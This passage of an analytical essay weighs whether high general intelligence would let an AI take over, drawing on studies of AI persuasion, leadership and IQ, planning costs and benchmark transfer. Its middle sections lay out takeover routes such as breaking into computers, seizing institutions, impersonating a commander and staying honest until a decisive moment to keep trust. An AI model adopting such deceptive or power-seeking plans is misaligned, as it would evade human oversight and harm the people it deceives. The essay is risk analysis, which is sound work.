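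The independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model on texts from before 1900. He gave it descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the lift thought experiment that later led Einstein to general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It mostly failed, producing plausible phrases in the style of its sources without connecting the phenomena. Nick Levine and colleagues built a model whose training texts were meant to stop at 1930, but it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Wrong dates and digitisation errors had let later texts into the training data, so even a successful rediscovery in such a test might come from leaked text.

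These failures are weak evidence about stronger systems. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists historical models with between 340 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, and Hla's has 3.3 billion. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion. *Introducing talkie*, the announcement of the 1930 model, says the model was trained on 260 billion word fragments and promises a much larger successor. A bigger model would be a fairer test, but the supply of old text to train it on is limited.

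Modern models have the opposite problem, since their training data includes the outcome of each case. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave an open model with 20 billion parameters pairs of rival explanations and asked which one reinterpreted the evidence in a new way. Three pairs came from the history of science, and the researchers constructed two more. With the real names in place, the model chose correctly in 87% of 60 trials. When the researchers disguised the names but kept the statistics on how well each explanation fitted, it scored 48%, about the same as guessing. It still recognised relativity every time, because the formula identifies the theory even when its symbols are renamed. The model is far from the frontier, but the result is a good reason not to treat a fluent account of a past discovery as evidence that a system could make a new one.

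Sometimes a learner fails even with sufficient data. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleagues trained a model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. 张 reports that the model learned something about the orbits but produced a different, wrong law of gravity for each system. Unlike an agent watching the apple, which lacks the data to find Newton's law, this model had suitable data, so a better algorithm could fix its failure without any new experiment.

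*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) recommends testing AI systems both in invented worlds with hidden laws and with historical cut-offs. If the systems passed these tests but still found no comparable theory of the real world, the obstacle might be the state of physics and its experiments. That result would be the best available evidence of how much can still be learned by reasoning from the existing record.

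### Proofs and laboratories

AI has advanced very quickly in mathematics, which needs no laboratory. Genewein and colleagues report that AI systems have proved that solutions of a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, can blow up in finite time. Another result is a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on quantum speed-ups, written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. One batch of work produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts.

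In May 2026 AI also disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mullainathan calls this a real conceptual advance because the system introduced some new, small-scale abstractions rather than just searching by brute force, though it drew on ideas already in the literature. The result counts against the strongest version of the abstraction barrier, at least in mathematics.

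A purely mathematical result can matter outside mathematics, for example in cryptography. In July 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, that its model Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures that was not yet in use. The attack effectively halves the scheme's key strength. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and the model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs.

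An attacker cannot deduce a secret key of 128 random bits by reasoning, because nothing else the attacker knows bears on it. Trying every possibility at a trillion guesses a second would take about 10<sup>19</sup> years. If a mathematical flaw halved the key's strength to 64 bits, a clever attacker would still have to guess, but the same search would take about seven months.

In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, the historian Benjamin Breen (2026) finds that models do best when experts have already identified the problem, the data are digitised, and, above all, people can clearly prove or disprove a proposed answer. HAWK met all these conditions. So did a problem in theoretical physics that a research roundup from Anthropic (2026) describes. People had chosen the problem, and models spotted a simple formula behind the complicated expressions.

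Models also know established physics well. Researchers at Yale and elsewhere reviewed 250 answers that six physics tests had marked wrong and found real physics errors in only 12. Leading models' scores had been as low as 30%, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026), and rose as high as 94% after the researchers corrected the questions. But a test with an answer key measures knowledge that people already have.

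Empirical science still depends on someone checking predictions. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) reports that Co-Scientist, an AI system that proposes research hypotheses, has made predictions that laboratories later confirmed. This is good evidence that AI can suggest experiments worth doing, but weaker evidence about how many experiments it saves, because the laboratories tested only selected predictions, and a few confirmed ones do not show how often the system is wrong. Some teams are building systems in which AI plans an experiment, robots carry it out, and the result informs the next hypothesis. This removes delays between experiments, but an experiment that depends on cell growth still has to wait for the cells to grow.

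### Which takeover routes need experiments

How much this matters to the transfer claim depends on what a takeover would require. Some routes need new science, while others need only facts about particular people, computers and institutions.

| Route | New laboratory science | What the agent would still have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computers | Little or none | How the actual targets work |
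| Earning or stealing money | Little or none | Market conditions and how people guard their accounts |
| Winning people's support | Little or none | How particular people respond |
| Seizing existing weapons or institutions | Little or none | Who controls them and how those people would react |
| Improving AI software | None, but many computer experiments | Which changes work at full scale |
| Inventing new weapons or materials | A lot | Whether the designs work outside a simulation |
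| Replacing human industry | Probably a lot | Whether new machines keep working without people |

The limits on experiments are a serious obstacle to the last two routes. A superintelligence could design a revolutionary technology by thought alone and have it working within days only if the design succeeded at nearly the first attempt. That could happen if existing data already determine the answer, but a high intelligence score doesn't guarantee that they do.

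The other routes avoid most of this delay. An agent can test software on its own copies of a program, and improvements to AI can go through many trials at digital speed. Genewein and colleagues point out, however, that larger trials take longer and that better chips need factories. For these routes, the missing knowledge is mostly about the present state of the world. Much of it is easy to look up, but some of it, such as whether an official would obey a suspicious order, may become clear only when the agent tries.

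A defender of the takeover argument can therefore give up the apple example and still have several routes left. Even the routes that need laboratories remain open, because people already run experiments that AI systems propose. *The Socratic PAUSE* warns that AI may produce discoveries faster than scientists can understand and audit them. An AI that needed an experiment for its own purposes might only have to suggest it as promising research.

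## Persuasion, trust and authority

An AI that gets people to run its experiments depends on their cooperation, and nearly every other way to gain power over people who could resist also depends on cooperation. Changing someone's opinion in a conversation is the mildest kind of influence, and getting them to make a sacrifice is usually harder. An agent has authority when people follow its instructions because they accept its right to give them, whether or not they agree. An agent can have one of these kinds of influence without another. A man may come to admire a charity without ever giving it money, and he may pay a tax he thinks foolish because he accepts the government's right to collect it.

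### People as environments

The universal intelligence score covers dealings with people. A conversation is an environment in which the actions and observations are messages, and the reward might be 1 if the other person ends up agreeing. But most of the partners a computer could simulate are nothing like humans. One repeats whatever the agent did last, and another gives in to the longest message. Such partners have very short programs, so each has far more weight than a human, whose language, relationships and suspicion of strangers take a much longer program to describe. An agent could handle the simple partners perfectly and fail with humans while barely lowering its score, for the same reason that the idler can fail on Earth.

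A capable learner with enough data about people would probably get better at dealing with them, so its social skill would depend on the data as well as on its intelligence score.

Authority depends even less on the score. Suppose an agent sends a guard the message "Open the gate" from the guard commander's terminal, and then sends it again from a visitor's phone. The guard opens the gate only for the first message. The difference is part of the environment, just as an agent's body is, so we cannot infer an agent's position from its score.

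### Stalin and the physicists

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, recalls defining intelligence to someone as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that he had basically defined intelligence as power, which would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. One could instead define intelligence as skill with abstract concepts, but the most powerful people are not the most skilled at this. Physicists, for example, do not run the world. Patel suspects that extreme power may correlate even less with this skill than with height, though he gives no data.

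Patel thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to collaborate with you. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, which gives him a lot of authority. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead us because their designers isolated and rewarded strategic reasoning. He contrasts them with the life of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, although having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, and does not expect a single AI to outthink the world.

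The Stalin example is a good objection to defining intelligence as success in the actual world. It does not refute Legg and Hutter's measure, which averages over all computable environments, while Stalin held power in only one. Their measure also counts expected reward, not the reward someone happened to get. If 1,000 equally able schemers compete for one dictatorship, at most one can win it, and his victory does not show that he was cleverer than the others.

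But this defence of the measure weakens the takeover argument. The score ignores Stalin's luck and the position he held in one particular world, so it does not rank him first. An agent could therefore score highly and still lack the luck or position it would need to gain power in our world.

Current training makes AI systems better at economically valuable tasks such as coding, and Patel thinks this kind of improvement is not strongly correlated with power. He does not deny that AI could seek power, and he accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. One reader replied that intelligence can still contribute strongly to power, although charisma, risk tolerance and a desire for power also matter, and asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president.

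In another reply, posted under a copy of Patel's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter argues that humans have to combine the talents of different people, so power goes to whoever can direct them. An AI trained on the right data could have both a physicist's understanding and a politician's social sense, and thousands of copies could cooperate. This is a strong reply to the picture of a superintelligence as a lone, awkward genius. It does much less to show that the system would have authority over humans, because copies that trust one another completely would still be strangers to the people they deal with.

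Both replies also rely on someone training the system in social skills, or on the system finding a way to learn them. They make a socially gifted AI plausible, but they don't show that a high intelligence score implies social ability.

### Intelligence and success among people

Human data offer a partial test of Patel's view. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) cites a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.17 between leaders' measured intelligence and outcomes such as their perceived effectiveness. Squaring this gives about 0.03, so differences in intelligence account for about 3% of the variation in how people judge their leaders.

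Antonakis and colleagues suspected that a straight line was hiding a curve. They tested a theory that Simonton had published in 1985, in which a leader influences people who are less intelligent than he is but can still follow him. People more than one standard deviation below him cannot follow him, and people above him can criticise him. If z is the number of standard deviations by which he exceeds the group's average, and Φ(z) is the share of the group below him, his influence is

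$$[\Phi(z) - \Phi(z-1)] - [1 - \Phi(z)]$$

The first bracket is the share of people who are less intelligent but can follow him, and the second is the share who can criticise him. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best value of z:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2} + \ln 2 \approx 1.19$$

On an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15, the ideal leader is about 18 points above the group's average. A leader 45 points above the average is safe from nearly all critics, but only about 2% of the group are both less intelligent than he is and able to follow him.

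Antonakis and colleagues studied 379 middle managers in 30 countries and had intelligence scores for 171 of them. They estimated the average IQ of the managers' subordinates at about 106, so the theory predicted that ratings would peak at a manager IQ of 124. On most measures of good leadership, ratings by followers, peers and superiors peaked at an IQ of about 120 and were falling by 128. These ratings measure how good a leader seems, which may differ from how well the leader performs. The researchers give the example of American presidents, the brightest of whom tend to perform better in office but win by the narrowest margins.

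The theory assumes that leaders do not simplify what they say, because doing so might seem condescending to some listeners and unsophisticated to others. If a leader could make himself understood by everyone, only his advantage in solving problems would matter, and more intelligence would keep helping, with diminishing returns. A chatbot is arguably closer to this second case, because it can explain the same plan differently to each person in private, while a manager often has to address the whole group at once.

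Studies disagree about how cognitive ability relates to income among top earners. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) used the test results of 59,000 Swedish men who had gone through compulsory conscription. Ability rose strongly with wages overall, but above €60,000 a year it levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them. The pattern was similar but weaker for occupational prestige. According to Linköping University (2023), differences in prestige among accountants, doctors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to cognitive ability.

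Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö found no such plateau among more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. They report, in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), that the top percentile of earners scored one standard deviation higher than median earners, who scored only half a standard deviation higher than the bottom percentile. Some high-scoring men earned very little, but almost no top earners had the lowest scores. The countries' testing systems do not obviously explain the disagreement, since *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation* describes the Finnish data as largely comparable to the Swedish. The University of Amsterdam (2023) cautions that the Swedish study covered only men, one country and cognitive skills.

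Even the Swedish plateau would not show that extra intelligence is useless to high earners. Both studies measure the average ability of men at a given level of earnings. The takeover argument depends instead on how much success to expect from someone of a given ability. The Finnish and Norwegian results suggest that very low ability nearly rules out the highest earnings, but high ability does not guarantee them. This fits both Patel's example of physicists and the question about a president with an IQ of 70.

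These studies provide little evidence about a mind far outside the human range. An IQ score mostly expresses a person's rank among other people. If scores follow a normal distribution, the most intelligent of eight billion people has an IQ of about 195, and no one holds a rank that corresponds to a higher score. Extrapolating from the studies' results gives absurd answers. A correlation of 0.17 implies that a leader ten standard deviations above average in intelligence would seem better than about 95% of leaders, while the curve that Antonakis and colleagues fitted implies that the same leader would seem far worse than anyone in their sample.

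### Experiments on changing minds

Experiments in which AI systems talk to people are more direct evidence, though earlier results varied widely. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that differences in context explain much of the variation in how LLMs compare with human persuaders.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, had 820 people hold short debates with either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent moved towards its position were 81.7% higher than in debates between humans. For example, if a human succeeded 30% of the time, GPT-4 would succeed about 44% of the time. Without the personal information, GPT-4's advantage was smaller and not statistically significant. Similar underlying effects can easily produce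 one significant result and one insignificant one, so these results don't show that personalisation made the difference.

A much larger study found only a small benefit from personalisation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Giving the models information about the participant, or training them to use it, added 0.43 points on average to the change in opinion.

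The effect of model size matters more to the transfer claim, since larger models tend to be more capable in general. A tenfold increase in computing power used for training was associated with 1.59 more points of persuasion. At that rate, gaining another ten points would take about two million times as much computing power. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but trained differently by their developer in the later stages, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a model to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive. Using its choices raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with one version of GPT-4o.

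These results give the transfer claim some support, because persuasion improved with general scale. But training specifically for persuasion could improve it as much as a very large increase in scale. A system's persuasiveness is therefore hard to predict from its general ability, and a system with modest general ability could be unusually persuasive.

Later experiments compared AI with skilled and motivated people. The human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the ten British policy positions that everyone would argue for, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The people whose opinions were measured did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The table shows how far each kind of persuader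 moved opinion, compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

| Persuader | Average shift, in points on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations, but the AI remained more persuasive. In the two studies that included the debaters, none of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the AI's average.

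The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across human and AI persuaders, that number predicted persuasion very well. The number of accurate claims predicted it less well, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false.

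So the experiments do not show that these systems understood people better than a world-champion debater does. In a real conversation, being able to write more than five times as much in a fraction of the time is still an advantage. But the universal intelligence score does not reward this speed. In the formalism, the environment waits for each action, so an agent that replies in one second gets the same score as one that takes 95 seconds if they take the same actions. AI's success in these debates therefore partly reflects fast hardware and fluent text, and is only partly evidence of general intelligence.

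Most of the change in opinion fades. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the comparison with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months. Among those who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. Someone who needed lasting support would therefore probably have to keep talking to people. Nobody has yet shown whether repeated conversations would build up the effect.

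### From opinion to action

AI can also get people to act, at least when the action is easy. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. These effects are comparable to those in studies of face-to-face canvassing, and often larger.

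The researchers found no correlation between how much a kind of conversation changed opinions and how much it increased petition signing. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. With those signers, the AI was getting supporters to act on a view they already held, which would be much less useful to an agent whose aims most people reject.

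The size of the effect also depended on what the AI asked for. In the first petition experiment, participants could raise money for the organisation behind the petition by clicking up to 100 times. Those who had talked to the persuasive AI made only 2.3 more clicks on average, and this difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out one petition about child poverty.

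In the comparison with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues also gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers whose firm had raised money for that charity for years. When participants got another £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave. The stakes were also low, since no one could lose more than £1 by agreeing.

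### Reach and trust

Experiments also guarantee the AI a willing listener, which an AI in ordinary use has to find for itself. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot secretly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

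This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. Other participants had one openly persuasive conversation at the end, which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In a vote on the policy, these effects would correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points.

The secret campaign had few opportunities, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more. The chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never encountered it. The estimated effect on people who did encounter the arguments was still only about 0.07 standard deviations, so lack of exposure does not fully explain the weak result. Passing remarks are much less persuasive than long arguments. Participants were somewhat more likely to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using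 it. A company or an AI that pushed harder might persuade more people at first, but it would probably be easier to detect and lose more users.

Trust can also fall quickly when people catch an AI misleading them. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people earned money for correct answers in a ten-question quiz. A human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer each person towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The human persuaders also earned money when they succeeded. People answering alone were right 70% of the time. Accuracy fell to 62% when a human steered people towards wrong answers and to 55% when Claude did.

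Claude's advantage began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question. After people firmly rejected a wrong answer Claude was promoting, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. In a follow-up, the model DeepSeek v3 was not significantly more persuasive than humans overall, though it was better at deceiving people, and trust in it fell similarly.

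Together with the debate results, this suggests that false claims do an AI little harm in a single conversation but may do it a lot of harm in a long relationship. Success in short conversations with strangers is therefore weak evidence that an AI could gain the kind of trust that, in Patel's view, gets many people to collaborate. An AI that was honest until the decisive moment would avoid this problem, because its collaborators would have no earlier lies to discover.

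### What obedience would take

None of these experiments measured obedience. A 13-point shift on an agreement scale is an average change in what people report, and it doesn't measure how likely any of them are to break a law or open a locked door for the persuader. It does show that current AI can influence many ordinary people within minutes using only text, but that is still far from the social superpower on Bostrom's list.

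How much persuasion a takeover needs depends on how many people have to cooperate. Suppose an AI has an even chance of winning over any given official. If its plan needs ten particular officials, and they decide independently, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. If it needs only one accomplice and asks 1,000 people, it will almost certainly find one even if each has only a 1% chance of agreeing. But about 990 people will refuse, and if each of those has a 1% chance of reporting the request, someone will almost certainly report it. Weak persuasion could therefore be enough for a plan that needs one helper and finishes before anyone can respond to a warning, but useless for governing a country, which requires many people to cooperate.

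People's willingness to obey often depends on whether they expect others to obey, so an AI could persuade many people one at a time and still have no authority over them. Suppose each of 100 officers will follow a new commander only if he expects at least half of the others to follow too. An AI might privately convince 60 of them that it should be in command, but if each of the 60 believes he is nearly alone, none will follow it. A recognised general can count on all 100 even if most of them dislike his orders, because each expects the rest to obey. To gain authority, the AI would have to change what the officers expect of one another, which private persuasion does not do by itself.

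An AI might avoid this problem by using someone else's authority. It could impersonate a commander or become a president's most trusted adviser. It would then have to influence only a few people, perhaps over months of conversations that they started. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a related worry, that AI systems with bad objectives might persuade their auditors.

The experiments are more relevant to persuading a president than to winning over a whole population, but they leave out much of the difficulty. Their participants mostly heard one side from a stranger and had little to lose. A president has other advisers, who can argue back and have their own reasons to keep a rival out. If the AI succeeded anyway, it would have only as much power as the president had, for as long as he stayed in office and kept listening.

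## Planning against opponents, and whether ability carries over between tasks

An AI that had won a president's trust would still have to decide what to recommend and in what order, and how to respond when another adviser objected. Other routes to control also need strategy, because the early steps have to make the later ones possible, and the AI has to choose them without knowing much of what its opponents know.

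### What a takeover plan demands

Hidden information makes even an attractive step risky. An agent that finds a password in an unprotected file may not be able to tell whether someone left it there by mistake or as a test. If one in ten such opportunities is a test, an agent that uses seven of them has a 52% chance of failing at least one test.

Opponents also adapt. A bank that loses money to a fraud changes its checks, so the same fraud may not work twice. A chess player can adapt only within the rules of chess, but people who feel threatened can disconnect a network or pass a new law. The agent therefore needs a policy that still works when people do something they have never done before, rather than a fixed list of moves.

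An AI attempting a takeover also can't rehearse the whole plan, and games suggest how much rehearsal helps. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, report that the best models now win more than nine in ten games of Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, on its basic difficulty setting, although half a year earlier they had trouble beating it. Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, reports that three recent models are the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. Learning from only ten attempts matters for an agent that won't get thousands. But in games, unlike in a takeover attempt, losing has no serious consequences and the rules stay the same for the next try.

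An AI could rehearse in a simulation instead. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI systems might gain many lifetimes of simulated experience, train a specialist on it, and copy the specialist as often as needed. This would work well for breaking into a known type of computer. To rehearse a conflict with a government, the AI would need simulated officials who react as the real ones would, and it could not check that they do without provoking the real ones.

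### Why AIXI's planning does not carry over

AIXI copes with hidden information and adaptive opponents by considering every possible future, as long as some computable environment describes those opponents. No real machine can do this. Suppose an agent can take any of 10 actions at each step and then receive any of 10 observations. One step has 100 branches and two steps have 10,000. Looking 20 steps ahead means

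$$(10 \times 10)^{20} = 10^{40}$$

branches. A computer that examined a billion billion branches a second would need about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> years, more than 20,000 times the age of the universe. A computer 100 times as fast could look only one step further in the same time. This obstacle is separate from the uncomputability of AIXI's beliefs, and it would remain even if someone gave the agent a perfect model of the world.

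Practical planners use shortcuts, such as considering only promising actions and likely observations. With two actions and three observations per step, 20 steps have about 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> branches, which the same computer could examine in four milliseconds. Another shortcut is to look only three steps ahead, which takes a million branches, and then estimate how good each resulting position is. Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force search fails in chess and nearly every other domain beyond toy problems. The breakthroughs have come from better heuristics, simplified models and learned estimates of a position's value.

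A planning shortcut that works in one domain may be useless in another. A chess program can learn to evaluate positions from millions of finished games, but nobody has a comparable record of attempts to take over the world. A planner that discards actions that look unpromising will also miss any winning move among them.

The figure of 10<sup>40</sup> doesn't rule out machines planning far ahead. People plan their careers without examining every branch, because they think in large steps, such as "get a degree", and fill in the details later. A model trained on human writing can learn such steps from histories of wars, businesses and negotiations. Genewein and colleagues also point to theoretical work in which a powerful predictor performs most of AIXI's functions, leaving less to explicit search. They consider how close today's agents come to this ideal an open question, and they list robust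 planning among the practical limitations of current models. We therefore can't infer much from AIXI's optimality about how well a real planner would handle a conflict.

### Checkpoints and twenty steps

A common argument against AI takeover is that a long plan gives people many chances to stop it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this argument from popular writing and call it the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. Its first premise is that a superintelligent AI would have to pass several checkpoints before it could threaten humanity. People would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and be unable to shut it down. Another premise is that people have an opportunity to intervene at each checkpoint, and the conclusion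 is that they can prevent the catastrophe.

Swoboda and colleagues find the later checkpoints unconvincing because a superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, break into military networks, and keep backup copies of itself in many places. It could also become so entangled with power grids and banks that switching it off would do great damage. They think the first checkpoint is more promising, but it works only if people can recognise a dangerous system before finishing it and then cooperate to stop anyone from building it. They doubt people can do either, since new abilities have often surprised developers and no leading company joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023.

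Their reply about the later checkpoints relies on Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, which they take to include planning, persuasion and manipulation. This is a fair reply to someone who accepts that such a system exists but still expects to switch it off easily. It does not show that a system with a high universal intelligence score would pass the checkpoints, because the definition of that score does not include these abilities.

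The checkpoints argument also has a numerical version. If a plan has 20 steps, each succeeds 95% of the time, and the steps are independent, the whole plan succeeds with probability

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

So an agent that rarely fails at any one step would still fail at the whole plan about two-thirds of the time. But that failure rate depends heavily on what happens after a step fails and on how the steps are connected. In every row of the table below, a first attempt at any step succeeds 95% of the time on average.

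| Assumption | Chance that all 20 steps succeed |
|---|---|
| Independent steps, one attempt at each | 36% |
| One retry after any failure | 95% |
| One retry, but half of all failures end the plan | 59% |
| Opponents are equally likely to be weak (every step succeeds) or strong (each step succeeds 90% of the time) | 56% |
| All steps succeed or fail together | 95% |
| Exactly one step always fails, and nobody can predict which | 0% |

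Retries help most when failures go unnoticed. An agent can try a hundred passwords on its own copy of a locked file, but if it tries to bribe an official, the official may refuse and call the police. Fallback plans help too, unless the failure of the first plan alerts people to the others.

Links between steps can matter just as much. An agent that gets past one careless security team may find the next one equally careless, so early success is a good sign for the later steps. But each success might also make people more suspicious. In the last row of the table, an extreme case, the opponents are certain to stop the agent at some step.

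The number of steps also depends partly on how the plan is described. Dividing the same plan into 200 smaller steps, each with a 99.5% chance of success, gives almost the same result, 37%. We therefore can't infer much from a plan's length unless we also know how reliable the agent is at steps of that size. Even the original 36% would be an enormous risk of losing control of the world.

### One number for many benchmarks

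Evidence of how reliably an agent could carry out the steps of a takeover has to come from other tasks, because nobody can measure this by letting the agent attempt a takeover. It therefore matters whether ability on tested tasks predicts ability on untested ones.

If a common factor explained most differences between models, the prediction would be easy. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is built on this idea. It combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, into a single scale. Statistical models of this kind give each AI model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and estimate both from the known results:

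$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

Here a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%. Once a model's C is estimated from its scores on a few benchmarks, the formula predicts its score on benchmarks it hasn't been tested on. The transfer claim depends on this kind of prediction.

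A single factor is useful but does not capture everything. Lee separates the index by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | – | 167 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 162 | – | – |

OpenAI's Astra has the higher overall score, but Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scores higher on software. Both gaps are small, and Mantell and Stewart give Fable 5.1 an overall score of 166, so estimates for the same model can differ by as much as the gap between the two models. The figures are therefore mild evidence that ability is uneven across tasks, at least among models that rival companies have trained for much the same work.

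A common factor can also have a cause that doesn't extend to new tasks. Among schoolchildren, shoe size predicts vocabulary because both increase with age. Benchmark scores may rise together because developers spend more on each new model and train it on mathematics, coding and science at once. If so, a high overall score is good evidence about other abilities that improve with the same spending and training. Strategy against people who resist might be one of them, since it also involves reasoning and knowledge, but the correlation between benchmarks can't show this if no benchmark tests it.

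Ordinary office work provides a modest check on whether ability carries over between tasks. Epoch AI gave models realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in the later round, none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two at the top of its index. The highest benchmark scores are therefore compatible with inadequate performance on fairly ordinary work. The index may still rank the models correctly, because all six could fall short in the order it predicts.

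### Longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has the best-known measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. Length is the time a human expert takes, so a model that finishes a four-hour task in ten minutes still gets credit for four hours.

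*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months.

A takeover might take a year of skilled work, or about 2,000 hours. If an agent with a 40-hour horizon ran the same risk of fatal failure in every hour, its chance of completing 2,000 hours would be

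$$2^{-2000/40} = 2^{-50} \approx 10^{-15}$$

The assumption of a constant risk may be badly wrong, which would make this result less reassuring. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. An agent that can repair its mistakes is like one that can retry its steps. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow from 40 hours to 2,000 in about 20 months.

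Extrapolating that far is also risky because the same number of doublings can represent very different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly changed between two minutes and 30 minutes, then rose more steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

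The measurements also mostly cover software tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) calls this an important limitation and looks for similar trends in areas such as self-driving and computer use. Software tasks can be long and require many decisions, so the results are relevant to planning. But a program under repair does not detect the agent and adapt to it, and the agent can try again after a failed test run. A long time horizon is therefore evidence of persistence and error correction, but much weaker evidence of skill against an opponent.

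### Research work without an answer key

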